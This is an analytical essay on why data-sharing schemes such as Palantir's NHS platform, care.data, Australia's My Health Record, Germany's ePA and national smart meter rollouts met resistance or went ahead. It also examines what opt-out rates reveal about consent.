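The worst damage to trust came from a part of the platform called the National Data Integration Tenant. NHS trusts send it identifiable records, such as those on cancer waiting times. NHS England prepares the data there and removes the identifying details before passing it to the national platform. Anyone who works in this part may therefore see records that still identify patients.

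In a data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the risks of using personal data and who will have access to it, NHS England wrote that only NHS staff would have access to identifiable data on its patient data platform. In May 2026, *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* (Horton, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that NHS England had agreed to create an administrative role for outside contractors. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, had reviewed the assessment but did not know that contractors had access, and she asked NHS England to explain.

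NHS England admits the error and apologises in its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*. Three Palantir engineers had administrator access to support the system around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had limited access for particular projects. NHS England rechecks administrator access every three months, and one of its teams audits all activity every month.

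The minister responsible at the time, Preet Kaur Gill, had already apologised at the June hearing. But she also called the error a clarification, correctly noting that it had not changed who could see the data. An official added that the platform's website had described supplier access correctly since January 2024. The headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. There is no sign that anyone misused records or meant to conceal the access.

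The error still mattered, because Byrne and the Information Commissioner's Office had relied on the assessment when they advised on the platform. In Nissenbaum's terms, NHS England had misinformed them about the recipient of the data. In an update on 28 July, the National Data Guardian (2026) said she could not independently verify whether the engineers needed this access. She still supported the platform's aims, but warned that people quickly lose confidence when they are surprised by who can see their data.

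### Opt-outs and legal objections

By August there was a new minister, James Frith, who worried that distrust of Palantir was making people less willing to share data with the health service. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Frith's letter to the health committee, published by the committee on 2 September. About 60,000 more people had registered a national data opt-out in four months, compared with a rise of about 20,000 when NHS England announced the platform in 2023. Frith attributed the recent increase to media interest.

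This was only about 0.1 per cent of the population and less than a twentieth of the rise in June 2021. In the letter's comparison with that year, Frith wrongly wrote that GPDPR had pushed the opt-out rate up from below 1 per cent. NHS Digital's figures put the rate at 2.89 per cent before the surge.

Most of the 60,000 probably did not get what they wanted. In her original statement of 3 June, the National Data Guardian said that the national opt-out did not apply to the platform, because the health service was using it only to support patients' care. She later removed this passage as outside the scope of her statement and possibly confusing. If it was correct, hospitals went on processing these people's records with Palantir's software, while medical researchers lost the data because of a dispute about a hospital management system.

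By the end of September, the campaign group 38 Degrees had coordinated objections from more than 44,000 people under article 21 of the UK's data protection regulation, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). An organisation that receives an objection must stop using the person's data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. NHS England promised to respond under the law, and its need to manage hospital care may well count as such grounds. Separately, a health charity counted more than 85,000 formal complaints from patients to their hospitals.

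This dispute fits only part of the explanation that Carter and colleagues gave for care.data. The impact assessment gave people little reason to trust the platform, and many doubted that Palantir would serve the public good. But the platform did not change how GPs handle their patients' confidential information, so a health data scheme can meet strong resistance without such a change. NHS England had also published a great deal about the platform, so a lack of information was not the problem. Some of the resistance had little to do with privacy. People who object to Palantir's military work would still object if its data security were perfect.

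### Does the platform work?

In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, the government credits the platform with helping more than 100,000 additional patients to have procedures since March 2024, partly through better use of operating theatres. It also reports that delays in discharging patients who had stayed longer than a week fell by 14 per cent, and that 7 per cent of the nearly 94,000 people whose cancer care the platform supported got a diagnosis sooner.

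Scobie told MPs that nobody yet knew how much of this the platform had caused. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 operations a month before it joins and 1,080 afterwards. If similar hospitals without the platform went from 1,000 to 1,060 over the same period, the platform accounts for only about 20 of the 80 extra operations. The published figures lacked this kind of comparison. The starting point also matters. One MP said that Chelsea and Westminster, a showcase London trust, was measuring its progress from just after the pandemic, when hospitals were performing badly.

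Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, gave another reason for caution. Staff can use the platform to find "ghost patients", people who have died or already had treatment, and remove them from a waiting list. If 150 of the 1,000 people on a list are ghost patients, removing them shortens it by 15 per cent without anyone getting an operation earlier. An accurate list helps staff plan, but other software can produce one.

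MPs also interpreted a Financial Times analysis of the results in different ways. One said that Chelsea and Westminster had cut its outpatient waiting list by 84 per cent, while another said that the trust accounted for 84 per cent of the platform's benefit. Neither claim is a sound measure of what the platform achieved nationally.

Hennessy's network of data officers had found that the Palantir platform brought real benefits to places that previously relied on spreadsheets and paper. His own regional body did not use the platform because its existing system could do the same work. That system also included GP and social care data, which he credited to years of effort to win public trust. Rob Thompson, the health service's chief digital officer, replied that most hospitals had nothing as good as the Palantir platform.

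NHS England's *Evaluating benefits* describes an independent evaluation, led by Imperial College London, that could settle some of this. NHS England awarded the contract only in early 2026, and the final report is due in 2029.

### Extending the contract while planning to replace it

The Palantir contract ends in March 2027, after its first three years, unless the government extends it. MPs established this at the June hearing, although people often call the arrangement a break clause. That month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) to build a replacement or find a British supplier. In July, the health committee asked ministers to end the contract in the "interest of public confidence", as Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reports.

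Frith told MPs on 16 November that the government would instead extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years, to March 2029. A review had found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The review was probably right, because Thompson had told MPs that such a change normally takes one to three years and that NHS England would have to stop developing the current platform while the new one caught up.

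The government caused part of the time pressure itself, since MPs had asked in June for an early decision so that competitors could prepare. But the original procurement took more than 15 months, so even a decision in June would have left too little time for a full repeat. Hospitals that previously had few digital tools now depend most on Palantir. Gill assured MPs that the NHS owns the intellectual property and could take it to a new supplier. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault where customers use the bank's tools and have to leave some of them behind if they move to another bank.

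Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. It will favour open standards, which make it easier to change supplier. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Palantir welcomed the decision, but the Doctors' Association UK called it a missed opportunity in its statement *Palantir* (DAUK, 2026).

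The backlash has therefore not halted the platform or yet removed its supplier, Palantir. It may have cut the last two years from a contract that could have run until 2031, but that depends on a tight tender schedule. A tender that starts in July 2027 will end in January 2029, two months before the contract does, but one that starts after September will end too late, and the contract allows further extensions of one year at a time. Campaigners want NHS England to write its exit plan now, before it has chosen a new supplier.

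## When does an opt-out settle a dispute, and when does it fail?

An opt-out removes the complaint that a scheme is compulsory, and its operator can then cite a low refusal rate as proof that the public agrees. But some people stay in only because they haven't heard of the scheme or never get round to leaving. The refusal rate also doesn't predict whether a scheme will survive. Australia kept its national health record after about one person in ten had opted out, while England dropped the start date for its GP data collection in 2021 after one in twenty had.

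### How much a default changes

In 2003 the decision researchers Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an experiment that asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group had to imagine moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and could confirm or change that status. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they declined, and had the same choice. A third group had to choose without a default.

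According to The Decision Lab's *How default settings doubled organ donation rates in the US*, 42 per cent agreed to donate under an opt-in default, 82 per cent under an opt-out default, and 79 per cent with no default.

The group without a default shows what people choose when they have to decide. The opt-out result differed from that group's by only three points, which could easily be chance with only about fifty people in each group. The opt-in missed many people who would have agreed if they had been forced to decide.

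This favours opt-outs only where most people already support the scheme. Suppose 40 per cent of patients would share their records if asked, and an opt-out enrols 80 per cent. Half of those enrolled would be there against their preference, but the enrolment figure would be the same as if they had all wanted to share.

The experiment also made refusing very easy, and 18 per cent of participants opted out. *The Opt-Out Option*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that fewer than 1 per cent opt out in most European countries where people are donors by default. Johnson and Goldstein suspected that the forms, phone calls and letters required to opt out were too much trouble for most people. In an article from Columbia Business School, Johnson also suggested that people see a default as a kind of recommendation.

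A low opt-out rate may reflect consent, inertia or ignorance. If 4 patients in 100 opt out, the other 96 may all be content, or 30 of them may want to leave but keep putting it off, or 40 may never have heard of the scheme. The rate is 4 per cent in every case, so researchers can tell these cases apart only by asking patients.

Enrolment also does not guarantee that a scheme achieves its purpose. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors in how many organs people donate, and that hospitals also need the means to procure and transplant them. Similarly, a health record is of little use to the patient if no doctor opens it.

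### The Dutch opt-in

In 2011 the Dutch Senate rejected the bill for a national patient record, two years after it had refused to make smart meters compulsory. Care providers then continued with a private exchange network, the LSP. SmartHealth's *Mag ik u wat vragen* (2014) explains that providers needed a patient's explicit consent to share her data through it.

The opt-in answered the objection to the new network, but it did not cover older systems. SmartHealth found that out-of-hours GP centres still relied heavily on these, and that nobody had ever asked patients' permission for them. A project manager at one centre thought this was probably unlawful, strictly speaking, but said they had always done it that way. A patient who declined the LSP might therefore still have her data exchanged through a system she had never heard of.

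The LSP has no opt-out rate because it includes only patients who have agreed. Silence is ambiguous here too, because a patient who has not consented may have refused, or her doctor may never have asked.

### Australia's My Health Record

My Health Record holds documents such as test results and medicine lists that patients and their doctors can both see. It began as an opt-in scheme. In 2016 the government tried an opt-out on 971,000 people, and only 1.9 per cent declined a record, according to iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*.

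The government extended the opt-out to the whole country in 2018, and this time the refusal rate was about five times as high. GovTech Review's *The ins and outs of My Health Record* gives a participation rate of 90.1 per cent at the end of the opt-out period on 31 January 2019, which means that more than 2.5 million of the roughly 25.4 million eligible people had opted out. iTnews reports 1.147 million opt-outs by the end of October, so more than half came in the last three months.

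The trial was a poor guide partly because it took place without a national debate. Many people in it may have stayed in because nobody had given them a reason to think about leaving. By 2018, Australians were publicly worrying about whether the government and others could see their medical history. SBS reported that the opposition's health spokesperson blamed the government's "rushed implementation" for the opt-out rate. The head of the agency responsible said the rate was roughly what he had expected.

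The dispute also changed the law. In late 2018 Parliament required police to get a court order before seeing a record. From 24 January 2019, people who cancelled a record could have its contents permanently deleted. The government had previously kept this information, so the change made leaving late more worthwhile. By then some 300,000 people had cancelled or were about to, in addition to those who had opted out beforehand.

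The opt-out calmed the dispute but did not win over most of the people who objected. Cancellations and returns soon levelled off. SBS's *MyHealth opt-in and opt-out rates level* reports that 23,528 people cancelled their records in the period after 22 February 2019, and 22,129 opted back in. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record statistics July 2026* (2026) counts 546,000 people who have registered after earlier opting out or cancelling. At least 2.8 million had opted out or cancelled, so no more than about a fifth have come back.

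Few patients use the privacy controls. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record statistics May 2026* (2026) reports that 34,000 people checked that month who had opened their record, or roughly one for every 740 records. Just over 70,000 have set advanced access controls. The agency believes Australians trust the system to keep their data secure, but use would also be low if people did not know the controls existed.

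Clinicians now use the records more. In *My Health Record use surges as Agency improves access for clinicians* (2026), the agency says that clinicians' views of pathology reports have risen by 642 per cent since May 2023, when the government announced a policy of sharing results by default. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, which may have been small. But the growth came more than four years after the opt-out period, so giving people a record was not enough to get clinicians to use it.

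### Germany's electronic patient record

Germany introduced its electronic patient record, the ePA, as an opt-in in 2021. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2023) describes how patients had to apply to their health insurer, then separately allow the creation of the record, the uploading of data and its use by doctors and hospitals. Hardly anyone used the ePA, and *Status quo ePA für alle*, from gematik, the agency that runs Germany's digital health network, attributes this to the number of hurdles.

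The government decided to give everyone with statutory health insurance a record unless they objected. In the Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2022 survey, 65 per cent of people favoured this, but support was 70 per cent in the west and only 46 per cent in the east, where a third did not want a record at all. The federal data protection commissioner, BfDI, said the bill would replace a record that patients request and manage by consent with one that the law orders. Ulrich Kelber, the commissioner at the time, thought an opt-out showed distrust of patients. In *Datenschutzexperte* he complained that the government was blaming them for not using a record that had offered them almost no benefit.

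The system's security then came into question. The government described these events in *Sicherheitsbedenken bei der elektronischen Patientenakte „ePA für alle“* (Bundesregierung, 2025), an answer to members of parliament. Outside researchers warned gematik of a weakness in August 2024, but gematik considered an attack unlikely. In mid-December the researchers showed gematik a new way to obtain the electronic card that identifies a doctor's practice. They presented their findings on 27 December at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

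An attacker with such a card and a manipulated access device could try one patient identifier after another until a record opened, without needing to know whose it was. The members of parliament said this put every record at risk, and 28 patient, medical and digital organisations asked the government to delay the national launch until it had closed all the gaps.

The government went ahead with a pilot on 15 January 2025 but restricted it to providers on an approved list. Before the national start it promised stricter rules for issuing and blocking cards, monitoring for unusual access, and a new proof that the patient was in treatment. This proof would include details that only the patient's card or her insurer holds, so guessing identifiers would no longer be enough. The national start followed at the end of April.

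In the same answer, the government said that health data needs very strong protection under both an opt-in and an opt-out. Each record does, but the default changes who bears the risk. An opt-in limits exposure from a flaw to people who decided that a record was worth having, whereas an opt-out also exposes millions who never considered the matter.

### How many Germans refused?

The day before Germany's electronic patient record started nationwide, the health minister said that about 5 per cent of patients had objected, according to PTA IN LOVE's *ePA*, an article on a website for pharmacy staff. Later figures vary. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakten füllen sich* (2026) reports that just over 73 million of the 74.5 million people with statutory insurance have a record, so about 2 per cent lack one. Projekt 29's *Elektronische Patientenakte bekannt, aber noch nicht verstanden*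 reports a survey for the data protection commissioner in which 7 per cent said they had objected. vzbv's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026), a survey for the federation of German consumer organisations, found that 9 per cent of those who knew of the record had objected to it or deleted it.

The surveys left out children, but that could explain the gap between 7 or 9 per cent and 2 per cent only if most insured people were children. Some respondents may have objected to only one use of the data, or may have misremembered. Some may also believe they have refused a record that in fact exists. The difference between 2 and 7 per cent is more than 3.5 million people, so the insurers have good reason to find out what explains it.

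Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026) reports that up to nine in ten respondents to the commissioner's survey wanted to keep their record, and the others had either objected or still meant to. If 7 per cent had already objected, about 3 per cent wanted to leave but had not yet done so, so on these figures inertia explains rather little of why people stayed in.

Ignorance is a bigger problem. In the same survey, 43 per cent did not know that they would get a record unless they objected, according to another PTA IN LOVE article titled *ePA*. Of the people in vzbv's survey who had heard of the record, 74 per cent did not know that researchers might use its data in future. Most Germans would probably keep the record if asked, but that doesn't show that they accept a secondary use they don't know about.

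### Having a record and using it

The table gives the latest figures for the two opt-out schemes. The agencies count different things, so the rows on use are not directly comparable.

| | Australia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Became opt-out | 2018 | 2025 |
| People with a record | 25.16 million (July 2026) | Just over 73 million (October 2026) |
| Refused | 9.9% (January 2019) | About 2% have no record (October 2026); 7–9% say they objected (November 2025) |
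| Patients' use | 34,000 checked who had opened their record (May 2026) | About 5.85 million, or 8%, registered for the app (September 2026) |
| Use of the contents | 7.67 million records viewed (May 2026) | More than 35 million medication lists opened a week (October 2026) |

German estimates of use vary even more than those of refusal. *Bekannt, aber kaum genutzt* (Hesse, 2026) reports that a survey for a pharmaceutical industry association found that 23.5 per cent of people use the record, almost three times the share who have registered for the app. Some respondents may have counted their doctor's use of the record as their own.

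Doctors use the electronic patient record far more than patients do. Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports that 82,000 of 98,500 practices take part and that providers upload three million documents a week. Nearly seven in ten practices use the record intensively, according to Bitkom's *Die elektronische Patientenakte wird 1 Jahr alt* (2026), a press release from the digital industry association. Doctors appear to read less than they write. According to gematik's *Ein Jahr ePA für alle* (2026), doctors and patients had uploaded more than 100 million documents and downloaded 37.4 million by April 2026.

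### What uneven refusal does to the data

Even a low opt-out rate can bias the data if the people who opt out differ from those who stay. In a hypothetical population of one million, 2 per cent have a particular disease. Overall, 5 per cent of people opt out, but 15 per cent of those with the disease do.

| | Population | Opt out | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Not ill | 980,000 | 47,000 | 933,000 |
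| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |

A researcher who sees only the remaining records finds 17,000 ill people among 950,000, or about 1.8 per cent. A health service that used this rate to plan for the whole population would expect about 17,900 patients and have 2,100 too few places. If ill people had opted out at the same rate as everyone else the year before, the disease would also seem to have declined by about a tenth, even though just as many people were ill.

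The size of the error depends on how the share of ill people who stay compares with the share of everyone who stays:

measured rate = true rate × (share of the ill who stay ÷ share of everyone who stays)

If 2% of a population has an illness, and 15% of those who are ill opt out compared with 5% of the population overall, the measured rate is 2% × (0.85 ÷ 0.95) = 1.79%. If only 5% of the ill had opted out, the measured rate would be correct. A larger population would not fix the error, because the same fraction of patients would be missing.

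Researchers can correct for some of the bias that opt-outs cause. If they know that young people opt out twice as often, they can give the remaining young people more weight. They cannot do this when the illness itself is the reason for refusing, as it might be with HIV or depression, because they don't know how many ill people are missing. A comparison of two drugs among the patients who stayed may still be sound, as long as those who left would have responded to the drugs in the same way.

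The 15 per cent figure is invented, and real patients might behave differently. Ill people have more to hide but also gain more from a doctor who knows their history. Attitudes differed between regions in the 2022 German survey, which makes uneven refusal plausible, but we cannot tell from this whether ill people refuse more often.

An opt-in can distort the data much more than an opt-out can. Suppose that, in the same population of one million, 20,000 people have a disease. Only 20 per cent of the population join the database, but 30 per cent of the ill do because they see why it matters. The database then holds 6,000 ill people among 200,000, so the disease looks 50 per cent more common than it is.

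### Conditions for an opt-out that works

Silence is good evidence of consent only if other explanations for it are unlikely. People who do nothing have probably accepted a scheme if they knew about it, could have refused easily and without losing anything, and would have had their refusal honored. An operator can check these conditions before collecting any data. They apply equally to the settings that let users stop their conversations from being used to train AI products.

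| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| People know of the opt-out | Ask a random sample what will happen to their data if they do nothing |
| It takes one step | Count how many of those who start to opt out also finish |
| It covers every recipient | List everyone who gets the data and see whom an objection stops |
| The operator honours it | Register test objections, then look for those records in the data that leaves the system |
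| Refusing costs nothing | Compare the prices and service that refusers and others get |

The operator would have to fix the pass marks in advance, since otherwise it could call almost any result good enough.

People in Germany were poorly informed about the record, although the law obliges insurers to give them full information about it. In vzbv's survey, 74 per cent of those who had heard of the record had done so through the media and only 45 per cent through a personal message from their insurer. Asking people whether they have heard of it is also too easy a test of knowledge, because 94 per cent said they had, but most of them did not know about the research.

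Deciding what counts as one step is harder. Germans can refuse the whole electronic patient record, or keep it and object to particular uses, according to a guide from Bavaria's data protection regulator (Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz, *Widerspruchsrechte der Versicherten bei der elektronischen Patientenakte*, 2025). Someone who wants her doctors to see the record but not researchers has to make a separate objection, according to the insurers' standard information for patients (GKV-Spitzenverband, *Informationsmaterial nach § 343 Abs.1a SGB V*, 2026). A single button for refusing everything would be simpler, but she would have to give up the medical benefit to avoid the research. One form that listed each use, with a box for refusing all of them, would avoid both problems. It should not require the app, which only about 8 per cent of people have set up.

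An objection does little if it stops only some recipients from getting the data or if nobody applies it. In England, the health service did not apply about 700,000 objections to care.data for up to two years. Patients also change doctors and insurers, so their objections have to move with them. In Germany, an objection remains valid after a change of insurer, according to the insurer HEK's information for its members, *Informationsmaterial nach § 343 Abs.1a SGB V* (2026).

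People who opt out usually lose the benefit of what they refuse, and that loss is not a penalty. For example, a patient without a shared record can't expect a new doctor to find her medicines in it. A higher insurance premium or a longer wait for an appointment would be a penalty. The Dutch meter law of 2011 met the no-penalty condition fairly well, because a household could choose any of its four options without paying more for electricity.

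Even when an opt-out passes all five checks, some people may stay in out of habit or because they take the default for official advice. An operator can measure this as Johnson and Goldstein did, by requiring a random sample to choose without a default. If 20 per cent of the sample refuse but only 4 per cent of the population opt out, about 16 per cent of people are in a scheme they would turn down if they had to choose. If the two figures are close, the operator has a much better claim to public support than it could make from the opt-out rate alone.

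### Opt-out or opt-in?

The best argument for an opt-out is that the data will be nearly complete and patients won't have to do anything. Germany tried an opt-in for four years, and hardly anyone used the record. The people an opt-in misses may also be those who need a record most. Projekt 29 reports that active users of the German record are more often under 40 and well educated, and people who volunteer for a record would probably resemble them.

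The best reply is that complete records may still be poor data. On 1 December 2026 the consumer federation vzbv reported in *Gesundheitsdaten* that billing data in the German record is repeatedly wrong. It had asked consumers to send in their experiences, so the report doesn't show how common the errors are. But people who never look at their record cannot correct it, and 71 per cent of people in vzbv's earlier survey did not manage theirs. Germany's old opt-in was also unusually laborious, with three separate approvals, so its failure is weak evidence about how an opt-in that takes one minute at the doctor's would do.

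The case for an opt-in is that only an explicit "yes" shows that someone has made a choice. An operator that needs a yes has to explain the scheme well enough to get one, whereas an operator relying on an opt-out benefits when people don't pay attention. This argument is a serious one when patient data is put to secondary uses such as research, which patients don't expect and which do little for their own treatment.

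But an opt-in also treats silence as an answer, in this case a refusal. In the donation experiment, it left out nearly half of those who would have agreed if made to choose. If too few patients sign up and researchers miss a dangerous side effect as a result, other patients are harmed by a choice that most people never made.

A scheme could avoid part of this dispute by asking everyone directly. If German doctors spent two minutes on the question with each of the 73 million people who have a record, it would take about 2.4 million hours, or about 30 hours for each of the 82,000 participating practices. That is a burden, but not an absurd one for a record meant to last a lifetime. Somebody would have to pay for the time, which the English health service failed to do with care.data. The scheme would still need a default for people who never see a doctor or decline to answer.

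## What separates the rollouts that stopped from those that went ahead?

No single factor separates the rollouts that stopped from those that went ahead. Compulsion, scandal and the commercial use of data each occurred in both groups. The rollouts that stopped did so before anyone relied on the system. If the operator could remove the part people objected to, the rest usually went ahead. NHS England could not do that with its two collections of GP records, because collecting the records was the whole project.

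### The cases side by side

In the table, "professionals" are people or organisations, such as doctors and hospitals, that the system needs to get or use the data. A trigger is a disclosure that started or intensified the dispute. Sunk investment is high if the system was already running on a large scale. GPDPR is the 2021 plan to collect English GP records.

| Case | Compulsory? | Veto point | Could professionals refuse? | Trigger | Commercial secondary use | Sunk investment | Alternative | Outcome |
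|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch meters, 2009 | Yes | Senate | No | None | Minor issue | Low | Old meter | Compulsion dropped, redesigned |
| care.data, 2014 | Opt-out | None | No | Insurers' use of hospital data | Yes | Low | Existing datasets | Withdrawn |
| GPDPR, 2021 | Opt-out | None | No | None | Yes | Low | Existing datasets | Suspended, no date |
| Dutch travel card | In practice, later | Ministry, courts | No | Broken chip | Marketing | High | Paper ticket at first | Redesigned |
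| Octopus, 2010; Suica, 2013 | No | None used | No | Sale of customer data | Yes | High | Single ticket | Disputed use ended |
| OMNY, 2023 | No | None used | No | Exposed trip histories | Not at issue | High | MetroCard | Page removed |
| Australian health record, 2018 | Opt-out | Parliament | Many rarely used it | None | Not at issue | Medium | No shared record | Continued, law changed |
| German patient record, 2025 | Opt-out | None used | Some stayed out | Security flaw | Research use | Medium | No shared record | Continued, security tightened |
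| Palantir's NHS platform, 2026 | In effect | Contract renewal | Yes | Contractors' access | Disliked supplier | High | Local systems | Continued, new tender |
| British meters, 2009–13 | No | Weak | No | None | Consent for marketing | Low | Old meter | Continued with data limits |
| German meters, since 2016 | For some homes | Courts | Many delayed | None | Not at issue | Low | Meter without a gateway | Continued slowly |
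| Estonia's data exchange, since 2001 | ID card, yes | None used | No | Flawed ID cards | Not at issue | High | Few | Continued |

Three plans stopped: compulsory Dutch smart meters, care.data and GPDPR. The other two were not compulsory, and Estonia's compulsory ID card survived. Smart meters in other countries are a better test of whether compulsion stops a rollout, because they provide more cases. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Intelligente Stromzähler*, which cites the EU agency for energy regulators, ten countries, including Italy, Spain, Sweden and Estonia, had smart meters in at least 99 per cent of homes by the end of 2025. In each of those countries, either people could not refuse a meter, and compulsion did not stop the rollout, or hardly anyone wanted to refuse.

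A veto point explains how the Dutch plan stopped, but in England the government and the health service gave up the two collections of GP records without an outside body stopping them. A veto point probably matters most when a government is determined to continue.

Whether professionals could refuse does not separate the rollouts as expected either. English GPs had a duty to supply the records, but both collections failed anyway. Hospitals were free to decline Palantir's platform, and 139 trusts joined it. GPs still had some influence over care.data because patients had to opt out through them.

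Six of the nine surviving systems in the table had a revelation, compared with one of the three stopped plans. This is probably because a system has to be running before anyone can discover a broken chip or a secret sale of data. Even care.data's trigger came from an older system that was already running.

Sunk investment comes closest to separating the two groups, because it was low in all three stopped plans. But it was also low when Britain and Germany planned their meters, and those programmes continued. Being at an early stage therefore makes it possible to stop a project, but not likely. I would read the column mainly as a measure of how much people already depend on a system, rather than of money spent. Commuters need the station gates to open each morning, whereas no patient or doctor had come to depend on care.data.

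### Britain's voluntary meters

Britain planned much the same smart meter as the Netherlands but let households refuse it. In *Britain's smart meter programme*, Brown used documents, interviews and his own participation to trace how the government arrived at its data rules. Officials considered privacy late, and a 227-page assessment of the options in 2007 did not contain the word "privacy". By 2009 the government had provisionally decided that one national company would carry the data from all the meters.

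Brown thinks the hostile reaction in the Dutch press and parliament was the main reason British officials took privacy seriously. They held workshops from January 2010, though one participant recalled that some officials feared giving privacy groups "ammunition". Energy suppliers wanted half-hourly readings by default, and one large supplier estimated that better demand forecasts would save £1 billion a year. Most companies running trials were already collecting half-hourly readings without telling their customers. They began posting notices on their websites after Consumer Focus, the official consumer body, complained.

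Under the rules the government had planned by 2013, a supplier could take:

- monthly readings without consent, for billing and legal duties
- daily readings unless the customer opted out
- half-hourly readings only if the customer opted in, except in approved trials

Companies that run the local networks could also get half-hourly readings, but only after the government or the energy regulator had approved a plan for protecting privacy. These rules were similar to the Dutch law of 2011. Parliament had little to do with the rules, because ministers could write them into the companies' licences under a procedure that gave it few chances to intervene.

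Britain's experience fits the idea that people resist a meter less when they can refuse it, but it is weak evidence because British officials had watched the Dutch plan fail and adjusted their own. If the Dutch Senate had approved compulsory meters, British suppliers might have got their half-hourly readings.

Brown also found that the late start had lasting consequences. Ross Anderson, a security engineer, had suggested that the government set common technical standards and leave the data on the meter under the customer's control. Brown thought that considering such options earlier might have produced a cheaper system with better privacy, but the government had become too attached to its central company to reconsider.

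### Estonia's visible records

Estonia's national data system covers much more than any meter does. Since 2001, public bodies have exchanged data through a network called X-Road. Each body keeps its own database. When an official needs a fact that another body holds, her system sends a signed and encrypted request, the other system checks that she is allowed to see the answer, and both systems record the exchange. Residents identify themselves with a compulsory ID card, which they also use to file taxes and collect prescriptions. Patients are in the national health database by default, but they can close their records to doctors.

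People can also log in and see who has looked at their data, for much of the data held on them. For example, a woman whose former husband works in a hospital can check whether he has opened her file. NHS England audits access to its Palantir platform every month, but patients in England have to trust the auditors. An access log doesn't prevent misuse, and it helps only if people look at it and someone punishes the offenders.

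A compulsory system can survive a serious security failure, as Estonia's ID card did. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of some 750,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. The government suspended the cards' digital certificates until their holders updated them, and people kept using the system.

Estonia's rollout may have gone ahead because of the log, or because the system saves people time. Estonia is also small, and it built its digital services soon after independence, when it had few old computer systems to replace. We can't tell from one country which of these mattered.

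### What caution cost Germany

Brown notes that Germany involved its privacy regulators and federal security experts in planning smart meters from the start. They chose a design in which a secure gateway handles all communication with the meter and sends each recipient only the data it is entitled to. At the end of 2025, Germany had the lowest smart meter coverage of any country in the EU agency's table, where the average was about 66 per cent. By 30 June 2026, it had just under 3.2 million smart meters, covering 5.9 per cent of its metering points, according to the energy regulator's figures reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesnetzagentur*.

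Much of the gap comes from parliament's decision, after a cost-benefit analysis, not to require a meter in every home, rather than from privacy protections. According to *Smart-Meter-Rollout realistisch bewerten* (2026), a paper from the energy industry association BDEW, only 4.7 million of 56.5 million metering points counted towards the mandatory target at the end of 2025. Most belonged to customers who use more than 6,000 kWh a year or have equipment, such as a heat pump, that the network operator can control. If companies had equipped all of these points and no others, coverage would still have been only 8.3 per cent.

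The rollout looks better when measured against the legal target. Companies had to equip 20 per cent of mandatory cases by the end of 2025 and reached 23.3 per cent, rising to 26.1 per cent by June. However, Jendrischik (2026), in *Smart-Meter-Rollout*, reports that the regulator now also counts meters that customers ordered voluntarily. Without them, the rate in the city of Flensburg would be 21 per cent instead of 79. He adds that the national share has risen by 1.5 points since December, not 0.4 as it seems, because the regulator's December figure of 5.5 per cent came from a survey that contained an error.

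Security rules delayed the start. A 2016 law planned the first installations for 2017, but companies had to wait until three independent manufacturers had certified gateways, which took until the end of 2019. The federal security agency gave its approval in February 2020, but in March 2021 a court in Münster found that approval probably unlawful. According to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the central question was whether the gateways could do everything the law required. An earlier BDEW paper lists some of the missing functions, including reading a solar installation's current output and supplying very frequent readings for extra services. The court was therefore objecting to missing functions, some of which would have sent more data, and not to the gateways revealing too much.

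The 2023 reform also suggests that privacy rules were not the main obstacle. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Neustart der Digitalisierung der Energiewende* (2023) attributed the slow progress partly to burdensome approval procedures. The bill abolished the security agency's approval and the three-manufacturer rule, and simplified the rules for delivering gateways securely. It also cut the most a household could pay for a smart meter from 100 euros a year to 20. It kept the gateway and added more detailed rules on deleting and anonymising data, but gave network operators more data as standard.

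Companies now mostly complain about problems other than privacy. In vzbv's *Smart-Meter-Rollout und Marktkommunikation* (2026), a survey of 199 meter operators, 80 per cent named complex legal requirements as a problem, 77 per cent frequent changes in the law and 74 per cent technical complexity. The survey did not offer privacy as an answer, so its results cannot rule privacy out. When BDEW asked 146 companies what had held them back, 114 named the work of connecting meters to their billing and other systems, 31 named certification or market approval, and 26 named low demand from customers.

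BDEW considers the strict security requirements justified but says they make the work much harder than in other countries. German meters are also meant to control equipment such as car chargers, while BDEW says meters elsewhere in Europe only measure. The association has an interest in blaming the rules rather than its members, and in March 2026 the regulator opened proceedings against 77 companies that had not started the rollout (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Jendrischik reports that 41 companies had still not installed a single meter by the end of June.

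Germany's caution about security probably delayed the start of its smart meter rollout by about three years and has added work since. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining delay comes from rules about who may see the readings. The delay does hurt households, because without a smart meter they can't take full advantage of tariffs that are cheaper when there is plenty of sun or wind.

### Three explanations

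In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that serves them badly: leaving (exit) and complaining (voice). He started from the example of the Nigerian railway. When its service was poor, the customers who cared most switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to make it improve.

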